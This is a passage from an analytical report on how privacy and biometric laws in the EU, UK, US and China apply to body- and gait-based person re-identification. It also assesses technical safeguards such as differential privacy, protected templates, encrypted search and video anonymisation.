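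City and state limits on police use are even narrower. San Francisco's 2019 ordinance defines face recognition as an automated process that helps identify or verify someone from their face, and Maine's 2021 statute also refers to the physical characteristics of the face. A system that ignores the face is outside both definitions. San Francisco also requires city departments to get approval for new surveillance technology of any kind, though voters loosened this rule for the police in March 2024.

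Legislators could have written these laws more broadly. From 2020 through 2022, California banned police from using face recognition "or other biometric surveillance" on body-camera footage. Its definition included behavioural characteristics, so the ban would have covered a gait search. It applied only to body cameras, and the legislature let it expire.

### The United Kingdom and China

The UK kept the GDPR's definition of biometric data after leaving the EU, and the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 did not change it. In the leading case, which concerns faces, South Wales Police scanned crowds against a watch list and almost immediately deleted the templates of people who did not match. Ed Bridges, a passer-by, sued. In 2019 the High Court held that the police had processed biometric data to identify every person scanned, including those not on the list, because each face had to be distinguished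 from the others to be compared. The Court of Appeal ruled in August 2020 that the deployments were unlawful, partly because officers had too much discretion over whom to put on the list and where to use the cameras.

The judgment did not cover gait or clothing. In December 2025 the Home Office began consulting on a new legal framework for police use of face recognition, and it also asked about other biometric technologies.

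In China, the Personal Information Protection Law, in force since November 2021, treats biometric information as sensitive. Article 26 allows cameras and identification equipment in public places only where public security requires them, and they must have conspicuous signs. Operators may not use the images for anything else without each person's separate consent. More detailed rules took effect in June 2025, but they apply only to face recognition. They require organisations to offer another way of verifying identity where one would achieve the same purpose.

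China has also published a national standard on the security of gait recognition data, GB/T 41773-2022. The standard shows that Chinese authorities regard gait as a biometric trait, but because it is voluntary, it gives the people filmed little protection. Since the same law makes a broad allowance for public security, its definition probably restricts a shopping centre more than it restricts the police.

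### Three records under the same laws

Suppose a shopping centre makes three kinds of record from its camera footage. The first is a text tag reading "red coat, tall". The second is an embedding of the whole picture, which the centre uses to follow shoppers between cameras and deletes after a day. The third is a gait template, which it keeps for a year to recognise returning visitors. The table shows whether each record falls under the biometric rules.

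| Rule | "Red coat, tall" | Whole-image embedding, one day | Gait template, one year |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR and UK GDPR, Article 9 | No | Probably | Yes |
| AI Act, biometric data | "Red coat" no, "tall" probably | Probably | Yes |
| AI Act, remote biometric identification | No | Disputed | Yes, when compared with stored templates |
| Illinois biometric privacy law | No | Probably not | No |
| California consumer privacy law | No | Possibly | Yes |
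| San Francisco and Maine face limits (police use) | No | Only if the face contributes | No |
| China, sensitive personal information | Probably not | Unclear | Yes |

**The tag** describes a group of people. Under the GDPR it is still personal data if the centre stores it with a time and a picture of the shopper, so the ordinary rules on purpose and retention apply. Height is a physical trait, but sorting people by height does not uniquely identify anyone. The Commission's draft classes a similar case, in which police filter footage for a slim, dark-haired woman of 160 to 165 centimetres, as biometric categorisation. This is high-risk only when the system infers a protected characteristic such as ethnic origin or health. Sorting by clothes does not count as biometric categorisation. A tag can still help an operator find one person, for example by searching for "red coat, tall" in a nearly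 empty station.

The embedding is the hardest case because it combines clothes, build and perhaps the face in one list of numbers. The centre keeps it to recognise the same shopper at the next camera, which is very close to the Board's example of the screens. Deleting it after a day does not take it outside Article 9, since templates that lasted only moments were enough in the Bridges case.

Under the AI Act, whether body matching is biometric identification depends on what counts as establishing identity. The Commission's draft does not limit identity to civil identity, so a name isn't required, and the template from a single picture of a suspect can serve as the reference database. If police take one figure from a robbery video and search the centre's embeddings for it, this looks like remote biometric identification. The outline example suggests it is not if the match relies on clothes.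 The draft also exempts the analysis of footage directly linked to a crime scene when police compare people only within that footage, even if the software compares faces. Use of the same embedding could therefore fall outside the rules until officers search for the suspect elsewhere.

In Illinois, the centre could argue that the embedding is not a scan of face geometry. A plaintiff could answer that the model computed the embedding from a picture with a visible face, but would have to show that it captures the face's geometry.

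European and Illinois law differ most on the gait template. European law treats it as biometric because it measures only the body, persists for a year, and is used only to recognise individuals. Illinois law does not, because gait is not on its list of biometric identifiers. In Illinois, the centre would need a customer's written consent to scan their hand, but not to store a year of their gait templates.

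A law with a closed list of traits is easier to apply because companies know what it covers, but it goes out of date as new traits become usable. A definition based on purpose adapts to new traits, but operators have to wait for regulators and courts to clarify its limits.

### Does tracking without a name identify anyone?

Companies that sell body matching mainly argue that the system identifies nobody because it never produces a name, and that it relies on clothing, which people change and which is not part of the body. Some industry groups have pressed for a narrow reading of the law. Before the Board finished its video guidelines, Bitkom's *EDPB Guidelines on processing of personal data through video devices* (2019), a position paper from the German digital industry association, asked the Board to reassess when people are uniquely identified. Eurosmart's *EDPB Guidelines on "video surveillance"*,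 from an association of digital security companies, stresses that three conditions must all hold: a bodily or behavioural trait, specific technical processing, and the purpose of unique identification.

This position has some legal support. In *Zellmer v. Meta* (2024), a US federal appeals court held that the "face signatures" Facebook had computed from photographs of people without accounts were not biometric identifiers under the Illinois law, because Facebook could not use them to identify those people. If that reasoning applied to bodies, an embedding that no one could connect to an identity would be outside the law even if Illinois added body shape to its list. The Commission's examples of the red scarf and the body outline also support the companies' position.

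Critics answer that singling someone out is enough. France's highest administrative court took a similar view in 2017, when it upheld the privacy regulator's refusal to let the advertising company JCDecaux count pedestrians by their phones near Paris. JCDecaux planned to scramble the phones' identifiers, but it wanted to recognise the same phone on later visits, so the court held that the data were not anonymous. The case concerned personal data in general, not biometrics, but it shows that privacy law can apply to tracking even when no one is named.

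A US federal appeals court reached a comparable result under the US Constitution in *Leaders of a Beautiful Struggle v. Baltimore Police Department* (2021). Baltimore's police had hired a company to photograph the city from aircraft, in pictures so coarse that each person was only a dot. The court held that using these records to reconstruct people's movements was a search that required a warrant, since police could work out who the dots were from where they went. The ruling binds only the states in that court's circuit, but it is a strong argument against the claim that tracking is harmless without a recognisable face.

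The companies' point about clothing holds for a search that uses only clothing, but it is weaker for a re-ID model, because embeddings also encode build. Even CLIP-ReID, which depends heavily on clothes, had a Rank-1 of 17.3% on LTCC when everyone had changed outfits, compared with just over 1% for guessing a person at random. Shoes, bags or backgrounds may explain part of the difference, but a company that claims its system ignores the body should be able to show that matching fails once these cues and the clothes have changed.

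On current evidence, the critics have the better argument under the GDPR, at least when the operator stores embeddings to recognise individuals and they encode the body, while the companies have it in Illinois and under laws limited to faces. The question is open under the AI Act. No ruling cited here decides how any of these laws applies to a whole-body embedding.

### Why a sign at the entrance is not consent

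Consent under the GDPR must be freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous. The person has to signal agreement by a statement or a clear action, and must be able to withdraw consent as easily as they gave it. For biometric identification, Article 9 also requires the consent to be explicit.

A sign at a station entrance does not meet these conditions for consent. Walking past it on the way to work doesn't show that a commuter agrees to be tracked, and the commuter may be unable to refuse without missing the train. A commuter who has read the sign may accept tracking to find a lost child but object to the use of the same records for advertising, and walking through the entrance doesn't show which uses they accept. Someone who changes their mind on the platform has no practical way to withdraw consent. Small children cannot give valid consent.

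In 2019 Sweden's data protection authority fined a municipality 200,000 kronor over a school's trial of face recognition to record attendance. The pupils' parents had consented, but the authority held that the consent was invalid because the pupils' dependence on the school created an imbalance of power. Passengers depend on a railway in a different way, but if the train is their only affordable way to get to work, it is hard to call their consent to tracking freely given.

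Consent from some people does not cover the others. datenrecht.ch describes the Board's example of a hotel that uses face recognition to alert its manager when a VIP arrives. The VIPs have agreed, but the system scans everyone to find them, so using it is unlawful unless all the other guests agree too. Hunton's *EDPB Adopts Guidelines on Data Processing Through Video Devices* reports that a business using biometric video for its own purposes will in most cases need explicit consent from everyone. If 95% of a station's 10,000 daily visitors agreed to body tracking, the other 500 would still pass the cameras, and the system would have to compute their embeddings before it could tell that they had refused.

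A separate entrance could work better. People who want to use a biometric gate would register and walk through it, while everyone else used an ordinary door outside the camera's view. The Commission's draft makes a similar distinction for the AI Act. Under the draft, someone who deliberately steps up to a sensor at a metro gate is an active participant, but being told about a system is not enough to make someone one. A separate entrance works for opening a gate, but it would defeat the purpose of a search for a suspect, who would use the other door.

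Illinois requires a "written release" for the biometric identifiers listed in its law. This can be informed written consent, an electronic signature or, for employees, a release signed as a condition of employment. A posted sign doesn't meet this requirement. An employee who refuses to sign may lose the job, so a signed release doesn't guarantee a free choice.

### Legal grounds other than consent

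Most operators of ordinary cameras in the EU rely on a legal basis other than consent. A shop usually relies on its legitimate interests, such as preventing theft. It must show that the filming is necessary and that the interests of the people filmed do not outweigh its own. A public transport authority can usually rely on a public-interest task assigned to it by law.

Neither ground is enough for biometric identification, because the operator also needs an exception under Article 9. Substantial public interest is one possible exception, but it requires a basis in EU or national law, with safeguards. A shop's general wish to prevent crime is unlikely to qualify.

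In 2021, the Spanish supermarket chain Mercadona paid a fine of €2.52 million for using face recognition in dozens of stores to detect people whom courts had banned from them. Spain's data protection agency objected that the system processed the faces of everyone who came in, including children and staff. The aim was legitimate and the list of banned people was short, but Mercadona had no valid exception that covered all the other customers. A body-matching system that looked for the same people would also process everyone who came in.

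This gives operators a strong reason to argue that their embeddings are not biometric. If they are right, legitimate interests may be a sufficient legal basis, and a sign is part of the required notice. Otherwise, the whole system may have no legal basis.

### Necessity and the scope of a search

When consent isn't workable, strict limits on what the operator may do are the main protection. The most basic is necessity. A shopping centre that wants to know how many people visit each floor can count them without storing embeddings. A search for a child who disappeared an hour ago may justify comparing people across cameras, but it does not justify keeping a month of records of everyone's movements.

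Necessity can also limit the size of a search. If police know that a suspect left a station through one of three exits within a given hour, they do not need to search a full day of footage from every camera. A narrower search also produces fewer false matches, which spares uninvolved people from scrutiny and makes the results more useful to the police.

The European Court of Human Rights applied a necessity test to face recognition in *Glukhin v. Russia* (2023). Moscow police had used the technology to find and then arrest a man who had travelled on the metro with a cardboard figure of a jailed protester. The court found that this violated his rights to privacy and free expression, and that using such intrusive technology against a peaceful protester was not justified. Its reasoning depended on what the police did with the match, so it should also be relevant to body matching.

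### What a warrant would control

The AI Act will require police to get authorisation from a judge, or from an administrative authority whose decisions a court can review, for certain biometric searches of recordings. Police must apply before the search or within 48 hours of starting it. If the judge or authority refuses, they must stop and delete the data from the search. Under the Commission's draft, the judge or authority should also consider which people, places and times the search covers, and whether a less intrusive method would work.

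Every police search of this kind must also be linked to a specific crime, threat or missing person, so police may not scan everyone at a demonstration in case a wanted person was there. They may not make a decision that harms someone's legal position based on a match alone. They must record each search in the police file and submit annual reports to regulators.

The authorisation rule has large exceptions for searches for missing people and for the "initial identification" of a potential suspect, which the Commission interprets broadly. In one of its examples, an airport uses pictures from social media to search its own camera system for a person wanted by police. The first search counts as initial identification, and only further searches for the same person after a match need authorisation. Yet the first search may reveal where that person was and whom they were with.

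A search that the law does not class as biometric needs no authorisation under this rule. An investigator could follow someone by coat and outline without asking a judge, and reconstruct the same route as one who used gait. National law might still require permission, but the difference gives police and suppliers a reason to prefer tools classed as non-biometric.

Warrants also come late in the process, after the operator has computed an embedding for everyone who passed the cameras. They control who may search the stored embeddings. A judge who refuses a request protects the person named in it from that search, but the records remain available for later searches.

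### Retention limits and notice

The GDPR requires operators to delete personal data once they no longer need them, but sets no fixed period. The Board's video guidelines suggest that a few days should usually be enough to discover vandalism, and that operators need stronger reasons to keep footage beyond 72 hours. A short retention limit greatly reduces what linked sightings can reveal, such as who regularly travels with whom.

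The retention limit has to cover embeddings, tracks and search results as well as video. Otherwise an operator could delete the pictures after three days and keep the record of people's movements. Some laws set very different periods. Illinois requires companies to destroy the biometric identifiers listed in its law once the purpose for collecting them is fulfilled or within three years of the person's last contact with the company, whichever comes first. China's 2025 regulation on public security video requires operators to keep footage for at least 30 days.

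Notice can't replace consent, but it can let people choose another route if they have one, and let journalists or regulators find out that a re-ID system exists. Hunton reports that the Board recommends a sign with the most important information and a fuller notice that people can read without entering the filmed area. For re-ID, a sign reading "CCTV in operation" would leave out the important fact that software links sightings of the same person. A useful notice would include this, along with how long the records are kept, who can search them and how to complain.

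An operator that monitors a large public area must also carry out a data protection impact assessment, according to RPC's *New EDPB guidelines on processing personal data through video devices*. This is a written analysis of the risks and the measures to reduce them. The operator should complete it before the cameras start matching people, and it is a good place to test whether an embedding encodes the body. If the operator publishes the assessment, outsiders can check the claim that a system uses no biometric data.

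## Technical safeguards and what they leave exposed

Legal limits on searches and retention protect people only if the operator respects them, so researchers have tried to build protection into the systems themselves. How much a safeguard helps depends on whether the threat is a thief who copies the database, the company that trains the model, or the operator who runs the searches. Most safeguards work against the first two, but an operator with permission to search can usually still track people.

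### What a thief can rebuild from embeddings

An attacker who can run the encoder that produced a stolen embedding can often turn the embedding back into a face, even without knowing the encoder's inner workings. The attacker embeds many public photographs, then trains a second network to reconstruct each photograph from its embedding. *DiffMI* (2025), a study of attacks on face recognition, reports that many companies treat embeddings as safe to store or send because a list of numbers looks anonymous.

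*LBFTI* (Shen, Gan and colleagues, 2026) rebuilt faces of 128 by 128 pixels from embeddings of 512 numbers. Its network generates the eyebrows, eyes, nose and mouth separately, then adds the skin and the rest of the image. Compared with earlier methods, the rate at which face recognition software accepted the rebuilt faces as the right person improved by 25.3%, and 85% of survey participants thought the faces looked more like the originals. Using an unusual encoder may not protect embeddings for long, since *GMoE-FTI* (2026) describes a single network meant to turn embeddings from many face models back into faces, including models not used in its training.

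These attacks are on faces. A thief would probably get less facial detail from a whole-body embedding, but could still infer traits such as BMI. A system like FarSight, which stores a separate face embedding for each person, would expose both facial detail and these traits.

*From Measurement to Mitigation* (2026) proposes a defence for general image encoders. The defence averages the embeddings of each person, finds the directions in which these averages differ, and removes those directions from every embedding. This method suits an image search engine that doesn't need to recognise anyone, but re-ID relies on the directions it removes.

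### Differential privacy

Differential privacy limits how much any output can depend on one person's data. A method *M* is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for any two data sets *D* and *D′* that differ in one person's data, and any set *S* of possible outputs,

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ.

A smaller ε gives stronger protection, and δ is a tiny allowance for failure. Suppose a thief thinks there is a 50% chance that a particular woman is in the data. Ignoring δ, the output can raise that estimate to at most e^ε/(1 + e^ε), which is 52% for an ε of 0.1 and 88% for an ε of 2.

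Adding random noise works well for totals. One visitor changes a shopping centre's daily count by one, so noise of a few dozen hides any individual and barely affects a count of 10,000. An embedding, however, describes only one person, and noise strong enough to hide that person also blurs the differences from other people that are used for matching.

CityGuard, the system from Fu and colleagues with the faulty fairness table, adds noise to embeddings in three steps:

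1. It shortens any embedding longer than a set length *B*, so that no two embeddings are more than 2*B* apart.
2. It calculates the noise level σ = 2B √(2 ln(1.25/δ)) / ε.
3. It adds random noise with standard deviation σ to every number and stores the result.

These results are for Market-1501, and the accuracy figures use a δ of 0.00001. The attack uses a classifier to predict from embeddings whether a picture was in the training set, and guessing would score 50%.

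| ε | Rank-1 | mAP | Precision of the attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| No noise | 97.5 | 96.5 | 81.5 |
| 2 | 90.8 | 86.0 | 54.3 |
| 1 | 86.4 | 79.6 | 51.2 |

A loss of 6.7 points of Rank-1 is small for that protection, and it doesn't fit the formula. With *B* = 1 and ε = 2, σ is about 4.8, while the embedding has a length of at most 1. Suppose the right picture has a similarity of 0.8 to the query and a stranger's has 0.2. Noise on the stored embeddings adds an error with a standard deviation of 4.8 to each score, so the right picture scores higher than the stranger's only about 53% of the time. To rank first, it would have to score higher than thousands of strangers' pictures. Changing *B* doesn't help, because the noise grows with it.

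Fu and colleagues therefore probably added much less noise than their formula requires. They also state that 100 queries with an ε of 0.3 each have a total ε of at most 4.0, but their formula for the total gives about 44. Providing this guarantee would probably reduce accuracy far more than the table shows.

Even if the figures were right, the noise would protect only against a thief or a curious user of the search service, because the operator sets the limit on queries and still receives the matches. In *Differentially Private Cross-camera Person Re-identification*, Maris, Matsuda and Yasumoto (2023) explicitly aim to preserve the ability to link images of the same person. They coarsen the pixels and colours of pictures to make other uses harder while keeping re-ID accurate.

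### Training without pooling the pictures

In federated training, several sites train one model together, but each keeps its own pictures. A central server sends every site the current model. The sites train it on their own pictures and return the changed weights, which the server averages before starting the next round. In the standard version, larger sites count for more:

w = Σ_k (n_k / n) w_k,

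where *n_k* is the number of pictures at site *k* and *n* is the total. If a site with 1,000 pictures returns 0.2 for some weight and a site with 3,000 returns 0.5, the new value is 0.25 × 0.2 + 0.75 × 0.5 = 0.425.

Researchers use federated learning to train models that also work on unfamiliar cameras, which normally requires pictures from many places. *FedARKS* (2026) found that ordinary averaging tends to lose subtle local details that would help at new sites. Its model has multiple branches, and the server pools only the global branch's weights. *FedBPrompt* (2026) is another method for the same task.

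Federated training protects the pictures from the company that coordinates it and from anyone who breaks into that company's server, but the model can still leak information about them. *Similarity Distribution based Membership Inference Attack on Person Re-identification* (2022) showed that a re-ID model's similarity scores follow a different pattern for pictures it trained on, which an attacker can use to tell whether a given picture was in the training data. Federated training also doesn't protect passers-by from the sites themselves, because each site keeps its footage and receives a model that is better at tracking people.

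### Templates with a key

People can't change their bodies after a theft as they would a password, so template protection tries to make stored embeddings, also called templates, replaceable. *IDFace* (Kim, Paik and colleagues, 2025) lists three requirements from the international standard ISO/IEC 24745. Nobody should be able to recover the original from a protected template (irreversibility), the operator should be able to cancel and replace it (revocability), and templates of one person from different systems should not match (unlinkability).

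*Cancelable Indexing Based on Low-rank Approximation of Correlation-invariant Random Filtering* (2018) describes the basic scheme, in which a random parameter acts as the key. The system uses this key to transform both the stored template and the query, and compares only the transformed versions.

PolyProtect, a method for faces, shows how such a transformation can work. It takes five numbers *v* from the embedding at a time and replaces them with one:

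p = c₁v₁^e₁ + c₂v₂^e₂ + … + c₅v₅^e₅.

The key consists of the coefficients *c*, which are whole numbers between −50 and 50, and the exponents *e*, which are the numbers 1 to 5 in some order. For the values (0.1, −0.2, 0.1, 0.3, 0.2), coefficients (10, −20, 30, 5, −40) with exponents (2, 1, 3, 5, 4) give 4.08, while coefficients (−15, 25, 10, −30, 20) with exponents (1, 3, 2, 4, 5) give −1.84. If the groups don't overlap, 512 numbers shrink to 103. After a theft, the operator chooses a new key and issues new templates, and the stolen ones no longer match anything.

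*From Classification to Consistent Templates* (2026) describes another method, which turns the biometric into a string of bits, flips some of them according to a key, and stores only a hash, a scrambled code that is very hard to reverse. The key 0110 turns the string 1011 into 1101, and a replacement key 0011 turns it into 1000. A hash changes completely when one bit changes, so the system has to produce exactly the same string every time. That would be hard to do when the person is a stranger seen from a new angle in a different coat.

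For re-ID, the main difficulty is assigning keys. PolyProtect normally gives each person their own key, and two templates of one person made with different keys don't match. This is good for privacy but prevents re-ID, because there is no way to tell which key to use for a stranger on camera. In *Is it Possible to Generate Irreversible PolyProtected Templates from Face Embeddings*, Krivokuća Hahn, Maceiras and Marcel (2026) faced the same problem with a system for distributing humanitarian aid, which has to detect people who enrol twice. They used one key for the whole system. To choose it, they tested random keys by attacking the resulting templates and discarded any key whose templates they could reverse. They found that keys chosen this way also protected other people's faces. Someone who steals the templates then can't easily recover the faces, but the operator can again link every template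 of the same person.

Protected templates can also fail. *Model Inversion meets Cryptographic Fuzzy Extractors* (2025) presents an attack that rebuilds faces from templates protected by one well-known method. *Reconstructing Protected Biometric Templates from Binary Authentication Results* (2026) describes an attack that needs only a login system's yes-or-no answers.

### Searching encrypted templates

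Homomorphic encryption lets a computer calculate with encrypted numbers without decrypting them. It is normally slow, so Kim and colleagues simplified the face templates. They replaced the largest values in each template with 1 or −1 and the rest with 0, so the encrypted comparison needs only addition and subtraction. A search through a million encrypted face templates took 126 milliseconds, about twice as long as an unencrypted search, and accuracy fell by less than one percentage point on standard face tests.

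One server holds the encrypted database, and another holds the secret key. The key server decrypts the scores, finds the best match, and reports it to the database server. A thief who copies only the database learns very little, but the operator still learns who matched, just as it would without encryption.

Similar methods exist for stored re-ID pictures. *PixelFade* (Zhang, Peng and colleagues, 2024) turns them into images that look like noise to a person but that the authorised model can still match. *Person Re-Identification without Identification via Event Anonymization* (2023) anonymises the output of event cameras, which record changes in brightness instead of full pictures. An attempt to rebuild normal images from the anonymised output gave poor results, but people could still be matched.

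### Anonymised video

*How important are faces for person re-identification?* (2020) found that blurring faces lowers re-ID accuracy surprisingly little. *ReGenHuman* (2026) adds that tattoos and clothing can still identify people.

Newer methods replace the whole person. *Generative Video Anonymization* (Chen, Thaqi and colleagues, 2026) presents MOSAIC, which first finds every real person in the video, excluding people in paintings. It then plans a new identity with a different age, build, skin tone and outfit. Finally, a video generator fills in the removed figures, keeping their outlines and movements.

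The test used people from the start of 50 original clips to search the end of the anonymised clips. Random guessing would be right about 2% of the time.

| Treatment | Appearance, Rank-1 | Gait, Rank-1 |
|---|---|---|
| Original video | 95.0 | 83.0 |
| Face replaced | 97.5 | 76.6 |
| Whole body blurred | 78.7 | 61.7 |
| Whole body replaced (MOSAIC) | 24.5 | 42.6 |
| Whole body greyed out | 6.1 | 21.3 |

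Replacing only the face gave no protection against matching by appearance. Replacing the body helped a great deal, but more than four in ten people could still be identified by gait, because the new figure copies the original person's movements. Some of the remaining matches by appearance may come from the background, which MOSAIC preserves. Greying people out looks safest partly because the detector missed most of them, and the test counts a missed person as a failed search.

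In *StablePrivacy*, Bharadwaj, Danier and colleagues (2026) found much the same for their own body-replacement method, which only halved the rate of gait matching. They also trained TransReID on anonymised MSMT17 images and tested it on the real ones, where it reached an mAP of 40.5%. That is far below the 69.4% that He and colleagues reported after training on real images, but it shows that anonymised footage can still help to build a tracker.

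Anonymisation protects people from whoever receives the altered video, such as a research group or a company that trains models, but not from an operator who keeps the original.

### Limiting what the operator can do

Encrypting the embeddings, adding keys or training at separate sites doesn't stop an operator from tracking people, because the operator needs only the search results to do so. Adding more noise would prevent this, but it would also make the search less useful. Some people want protection that doesn't depend on the operator. *This 'Digital Camouflage' Shirt Confuses AI-Powered Surveillance Cameras* (Koebler, 2026) describes a patterned shirt that made detection software stop marking its holder as a person.

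A safeguard can limit tracking only by removing some of the links or making their use visible. Four measures can do this to different degrees.

| Measure | What it takes from the operator | What the operator can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Deletion after a day | Searches of older sightings | Copy records or save results before deletion |
| New key every day | Matches between days | Follow someone within a day |
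| Matching inside the camera | A central store of everyone's embeddings | Send the cameras a new person to look for |
| Search logs | Secrecy | Run any search |

**Short retention** is the simplest measure, and it also limits what thieves can steal. An outsider has to be able to check that the operator deletes everything, including tracks and saved results.

With **daily keys**, the whole system would share one key that changes every midnight. Suppose a woman passes four cameras a day for 30 days. Without daily keys, an operator could link any of the 7,140 pairs formed by her 120 sightings. With them, the operator could link only the six pairs within each day, or 180 in all (2.5%). In the earlier example of five sightings, the operator could link the demonstration to the café later that Saturday, but not to the fertility clinic or the mosque.

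Daily keys work only if the operator also deletes the video and the unprotected embeddings. Otherwise the operator could reprocess the whole month with a single key. Names can also undo the protection. If a woman pays by card every day, the operator can use her name to link her daily tracks. Krivokuća Hahn and colleagues studied whether attackers can reverse face templates, so how well daily keys would work for bodies is still an open question.

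**Local processing** means the camera does the matching. In a search for a lost child, the operator would send the child's embedding to every camera, and each camera would report only its matches and discard the data on everyone else. This method can't find sightings from before the search began, and it restrains the operator only if the operator can't reprogram the cameras. *MIRAGE* (2026) applies a related idea to smart glasses, which hide each bystander's whole body at the moment of filming and restore it only with that person's consent.

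A camera that sends features to a server for matching gives less protection than one that sends only an alert, because the features can reveal who was in the picture. In *A Privacy Study of Sparse Collaborative Inference* (2026), a device processed part of a face picture and sent only the positions of its strongest features, without their values. An attack rebuilt faces from these positions and matched people who were not in its training data with a Rank-1 accuracy of 20.8%, about 44 times chance.

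**Search logs** can deter misuse and help to prove it afterwards, but they cannot block it by themselves. Misuse by people with valid access is a risk. Koebler also reported in July 2026 on a Florida police officer who had used a licence plate reader to surveil a woman and then stalked her. Logs are most useful when someone outside the organisation reads them. The Flock search records from Plano, Illinois, became public only because a reporter obtained them.

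### The case for keeping the links

Police can object that these measures also block lawful searches. If someone reports an assault three days later, deletion after a day will have destroyed the record of the suspect's route, and perhaps footage that would have cleared an innocent person. Investigators may also need to know whether the suspect visited the place earlier that week, but daily keys remove the link between one day's records and the next.

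This is a good argument against very short retention in places where serious crimes often come to light late, but a weaker one for keeping everyone linked across days. If a court rather than the police held the old daily keys for a few weeks, it could approve a search and then transform the suspect's picture with the key for each relevant day. The police could then search those days for that one person. They would still get false matches, but they could not compile a month of movements for every passer-by. The arrangement depends on the court being independent and the police keeping no unprotected copies. If the police held the keys, the arrangement would restrain them no more than an internal rule would.
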